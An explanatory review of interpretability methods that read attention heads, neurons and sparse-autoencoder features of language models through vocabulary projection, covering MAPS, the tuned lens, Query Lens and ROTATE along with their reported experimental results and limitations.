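In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) made it possible to check readings of value-output matrices across a whole model. They kept the table of token pairs but objected to reading off its highest entries, because tokens with long vectors get high scores everywhere and the top entries may come from only a few input tokens.

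Their method, MAPS, starts from a list of known pairs instead. For the relation "country to capital", it looks up the row for "France" in a head's table and checks whether "Paris" is among the ten highest-scoring tokens (25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary), then does the same for the other countries. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass, and Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. They used separate embedding and unembedding matrices where a model has them. In most models, they first passed the token vectors through the first feed-forward layer, since the result is closer to what later heads receive.

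They tested 20 relations, from translation to finding a word's first letter, in six models. They also ran a control that the hand-picked examples from 2022 lacked, replacing the heads with random matrices of similar scale. In five models, no random matrix qualified for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads.

The scores also agreed with what the heads did on real text. Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when they forced the heads to attend only to the source word, here "England". The correlation was often about as high when the heads could attend freely, but for finding a word's last letter it fell from 0.67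 to 0.36.

To test causation, they switched off the heads that scored highest for a relation and asked the model questions that depend on that relation. They compared the damage to its answers with the damage from switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
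| GPT-2 xl, country to capital | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% |
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, copying names | 205 | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A method that never runs the model can find 38 heads out of 1,200 whose removal wipes out the model's knowledge of capitals. Removing them barely changed accuracy on a control task, which went from 71% to 72%. Other sets of heads were less specific. Removing GPT-2 xl's heads for linking objects to categories, such as "tiger" to "animal", cut accuracy on that task from 71% to 32%, but also cut accuracy on a control task from 71% to 41%.

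In the Llama models, several relations showed little or no damage. A head can therefore have a clear table for a relation that the model can handle without that head, perhaps because other components supply the same answer.

Elhelo and Geva also tried to describe heads without choosing relations in advance. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 tokens whose vectors grew by the largest factor when multiplied by W_VO, and listed the top five outputs for each. In GPT-2 xl, these token-output pairs barely overlapped with the highest-scoring pairs in the table. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in each head's pairs. One head in Pythia maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps "Roosevelt" to years around 1940.

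GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of heads. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Graduate students checked 272 heads and, for 80% of them, agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern the students couldn't see. After correcting for this, roughly half of the heads are readable. Some of the other heads may do things that a list of token pairs can't express, such as handling idioms or word positions.

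### What decides where a head attends?

W_VO determines what a head does with a token it attends to. In GPT-2 small, the table for head 11 of layer 8 copies 88% of the names tested. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted only 23% of the names. When the prompt first gave examples of names being repeated, it promoted 92%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference presumably came from where the head attended. That depends on W_QK, which MAPS doesn't cover.

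Recent work on W_QK has mostly moved away from vocabulary projection. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) recorded queries and keys while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B processed prompts. One kind of prompt listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, then asked for one category. The researchers multiplied every entry of the query by every entry of a key, averaged the products separately for items in the requested category and for the other items, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys respond to a matching category.

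A single direction was enough for each of five categories. The researchers took two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, and swapped the parts that lie along these five directions. Attention shifted from one item to the other, much more than when they swapped the parts along five random directions. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also use information outside the five directions.

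Another set of prompts listed nine objects in lettered boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam was in. Here the heads used both the object's name and its place in the order. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. A table of token pairs might capture the match on "jam", but it can't capture a match on being second in the list, because an object's place in the list depends on the prompt rather than on the token.

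The method requires researchers to know which features to look for, since they must construct matching and non-matching cases for each one. It can also fail to separate features when a head encodes more of them in its queries and keys than its dimensions can keep distinct, as Lee and colleagues found in small attention heads they trained for the purpose.

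## When do the word lists mislead?

Researchers can check a logit lens reading at layer 10 by measuring how far it is from the model's final prediction, but a weight vector has no such prediction to compare it with. A neuron's token list shows which token scores the neuron would change if it were active, but not which texts activate it or how strongly.

Reading the token lists one neuron at a time can miss a rule that many neurons compute together. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the smallest GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model put most of its probability on numbers above 32. Much of this comparison is computed in the second-to-last feed-forward layer, but the token lists there show only vague preferences about years. No single neuron could follow the rule, because its ranking of years is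 fixed and the right ranking changes with the prompt. The ten most important neurons, scaled by their coefficients and added up, produce a rough version of the rule, and 100 or 200 produce a better one.

A word list also doesn't show the sign of the neuron's coefficient. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in Google's Gemma 2 whose coefficient was 2.76 on code that compares and subtracts numbers, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". The neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its coefficient is positive, but the list reverses when the coefficient is negative, and the neuron promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Its top tokens alone would describe only the first case, although the coefficient had a larger magnitude in the second.

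### Do the weights share the output's coordinates?

The logit lens and weight readings both assume that vectors from the middle of the network use the same coordinates as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that this assumption often fails outside GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often just the current input token.

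The lens also favored some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and found that in most layers they differed from GPT-Neo's real average output probabilities by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, which translate the residual stream into the last layer's coordinates:

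tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. This removed most of the bias and brought the readings closer to the model's output. But the translation makes it harder to see when the model has finished its computation, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

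Weight vectors have no final prediction to match, so one can't train a tuned lens on them in this way, but one can reuse the A and b learned from residual streams. Belrose and colleagues tried this on a small Pythia model and scored each token list by how similar its words were to one another. For value vectors, the average score rose from 0.080 with the logit lens to 0.163 with the tuned lens. The score for shuffled weights rose just as much, from 0.069 to 0.153, likely in part because b is the same for every vector in a layer and so pushes all the lists toward the same tokens. The paper states that the gap between real and random vectors was consistently larger with the tuned lens, but its figures show this for only five of eight kinds of vector, which don't include value vectors. In larger models, both lenses did poorly.

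Mismatched coordinates are a particular problem for weights in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the token embeddings. Projecting an early key vector through the unembedding matrix can still show which input tokens it responds to if the model uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding. Otherwise, the projection should use the embedding matrix.

### What does LayerNorm change?

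Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by its own learned gain and adds a learned constant. The division can't change how tokens rank, but the gains can. For example, if a value vector is (3, 1) and two tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tokens score 3 and 1 without the gains. Gains of 0.2 and 1 would change the scores to 0.6 and 1, so the second token would rank first.

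Geva and colleagues (2022) compared the top 30 tokens of GPT-2's value vectors with and without LayerNorm and found an average overlap of 64.5%. That overlap is enough to keep most themes recognizable, but many words change. Dar and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their formulas. Belrose and colleagues argue that one can omit it when reading a ranking if one first folds the gains into the unembedding matrix and centers either that matrix or the projected vector, so that subtracting the mean has no effect.

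Hanna and colleagues used path patching to test whether LayerNorm distorts the projections. This method feeds the effect of a changed prompt through one chosen route in the model and leaves all other routes alone. Here the route ran from a neuron straight to the logits, passing through LayerNorm as usual. The measured effects on the years had the same pattern as the projections and differed only in size, both for the three most important neurons in the layer and for the top ten combined. So LayerNorm does little harm here, but the experiment can't show whether later layers do, because the route skips them.

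### What do later layers do with the vector?

The attention heads in the greater-than study show how a correct projection can still mislead. After "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the token these heads promote most is "32", which would be a wrong continuation. The heads are passing the start year to the feed-forward layers, which use it to promote later years.

Projection leaves out such indirect effects, which can be larger than the direct ones. Hanna and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of valid and invalid years, then replaced the contributions of each feed-forward layer with those from a prompt whose start year ended in 01. For the ninth of the 12 layers, replacing its direct contribution lowered the gap by 14%, and replacing its contribution through later feed-forward layers lowered it by 39%. For the tenth layer, the figures were 28% and 32%, and for the eleventh,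 56% and 16%.

One can write the whole effect as a formula. Each attention or feed-forward block turns the stream h into h + R(h), where R(h) is what the block adds. If an earlier neuron changes h by a small vector δ, then R(h) changes by roughly Jδ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the slope of every output entry with respect to every input entry. After the block, the change is

δ + Jδ = (I + J)δ

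where I is the identity matrix. A second block does the same to the result, so two blocks give

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)δ = δ + J₁δ + J₂δ + J₂J₁δ

The first term travels straight through. The next two each pass through one block, and the last passes through both. With n later blocks, a value vector v changes the logit of token w, per unit of coefficient, by

U[w] · (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

Vocabulary projection keeps only the identity term, which gives U[w] · v. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a token's score and a single later block has a slope of −1.5 for that score. The block then adds −1.5, so the neuron's total effect is −0.5 and it makes the token less likely, even though the token is on its list of promoted words. A neuron in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 22 blocks above it, so the product expands into about 4.2 million terms. Projection drops all but one of these, though most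 may be tiny.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) use the full product in *Query Lens*. They tested it on features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each feature has a key vector and a value vector, as a neuron does. Query Lens carries the value vector forward through the later blocks to the output, and the key vector back through the earlier blocks to the input tokens.

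For the output score, the researchers amplified each feature after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the lens's top 25. For the input score, they took the tokens that most strongly trigger the feature in real sentences and calculated the share that appear in the lens's top 25. The table gives both scores as percentages. For the input scores, the logit lens and Query Lens use key vectors, while the tuned lens can use only value vectors.

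| Model | Output: logit lens | Output: tuned lens | Output: Query Lens | Input: logit lens | Input: tuned lens | Input: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 21.7 |

Query Lens improves results substantially on the input side. Plain projection of key vectors found almost none of the tokens that activate a feature, which is further reason to distrust it for weights that read input. On the output side, Query Lens raised the number of correct tokens in GPT-2 from about 3.1 to 3.8 out of 25, and for the two largest models its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the logit lens. Even with indirect effects included, the lists miss most of the tokens that a feature promotes. This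 may be partly because the Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, while turning up a feature is a large change.

The gains were largest for features far from the end of the network being read, as one would expect if indirect effects were the cause. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2, the logit lens list included "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and a row of angle brackets, while the top tokens with Query Lens were "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". Query Lens requires computing the Jacobians on a particular text, so the result is no longer a reading of the weights alone. The main tests also did not include neurons, though their outputs pass through the same later blocks.

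Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. They approximated each layer's response to 1,000 features with a simple matrix, and found that matrices for the same responding layer overlapped much more than those for different layers. But they measured overlap between the directions in which layers write their responses, not the directions they read. The result is evidence that layers write in different directions, but it doesn't settle whether each layer reads through its own small set.

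The "Jacobian lens", the 2026 refinement of the logit lens, also relies on Jacobians. Its replication on GPT-2 is disputed.

### Several concepts in one neuron

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to or promote several unrelated concepts. Their token lists mix these concepts or show only the strongest. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to separate the concepts using the weights alone.

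ROTATE looks for directions that give a few tokens extreme scores and nearly all others unremarkable ones. It measures this by kurtosis. Each token's distance from the average score, in standard deviations, is raised to the fourth power, and kurtosis is the average of these values over the vocabulary minus 3, which makes it zero for a bell curve. A token ten standard deviations from the average counts 10,000 times as much as one at a distance of one standard deviation. In two 7-billion-parameter models, neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts had unusually high kurtosis. The typical one ranked at the 90th percentile of neurons from the same layers in one model and at the 95th in the other.

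Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length that minimizes

1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

The cosine term keeps v close in direction to w, and λ sets how much a peaked list counts. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out in v and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results "vocabulary channels". One Gemma neuron's value vector has a channel for riding ("ride", "bike", "motorcycle"), another for parents ("mother", "father") and another for "mechanical" and "mechanism".

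In a test of the channels of reading vectors, a language model described each channel from its top tokens and some activating texts. A model then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the sentences that fitted. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Because the descriptions drew on activating texts, these scores don't measure what can be learned from the weights alone.

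In another experiment, removing one channel from a neuron's reading vector cut the neuron's response to nearly zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on the others. Some of this separation is built in, because each text was assigned to the channel that matched it best. For value vectors, the vector was inserted into a prompt that makes the model put it into words. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%. This shows that the model can decode the channels separately, but not that they have separate effects when the neuron is active on ordinary text.

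The researchers also tried taking a neuron's top 50 tokens as its first concept, the next 50 as its second, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of these groups passed the sentence test. In a second test, a language model had to pick the right description of an activating text out of five. It was right 4% of the time with the plain lists and 55% to 60% of the time with ROTATE, compared with 20% for guessing. The test covered reading vectors, so it doesn't show that the lists of value vectors are equally poor.

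Reading further down a list probably won't uncover a neuron's other concepts. About 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for random tokens. The neuron's plain scores therefore show almost no preference for these tokens, so the case for the channels depends on the behavioral tests.

The results by layer fit the earlier point about tied embeddings. In Llama 3.1, whose embeddings are untied, about 50% of channels passed in layers 4 and 8, and 71% in layer 18. In Gemma 2, whose embeddings are tied, the share stayed between 43% and 47% from layer 2 to layer 24. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. ROTATE also can't find functions unrelated to particular words, such as tracking position or adjusting confidence.

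### Do the lists predict what a neuron does?

Some neurons with coherent token lists do affect what a model can say about the concepts listed. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2025) selected neurons in Llama 2 and OLMo partly because their token lists were coherent. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, switching these neurons off made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts on the lists. Because the neurons were selected, this result doesn't show that a coherent list usually predicts an effect.

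Belrose and colleagues switched off the 20 value vectors with the most toxic token lists in the smallest OPT model. Toxic continuations fell from 50% to 43%, or to 39% when they chose the vectors with the tuned lens. The same procedure made no significant difference in four other models, including GPT-2 medium.

Token lists may be more useful when combined with other evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that descriptions based on both activating texts and token lists were better than those based on either alone. This makes sense, since the texts show when a neuron is active and the list shows which tokens its weights promote.

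Avrahamy and colleagues compared similar descriptions for 20 Llama neurons. For positive activations, descriptions based on both top tokens and texts won 67.5% of their comparisons, while those based on texts alone won 57.5%. For negative activations, the combination won 47.1% and texts alone won 61.8%. The sample is small, but we would expect this reversal if the top tokens describe the wrong end of the vector whenever the coefficient is negative.
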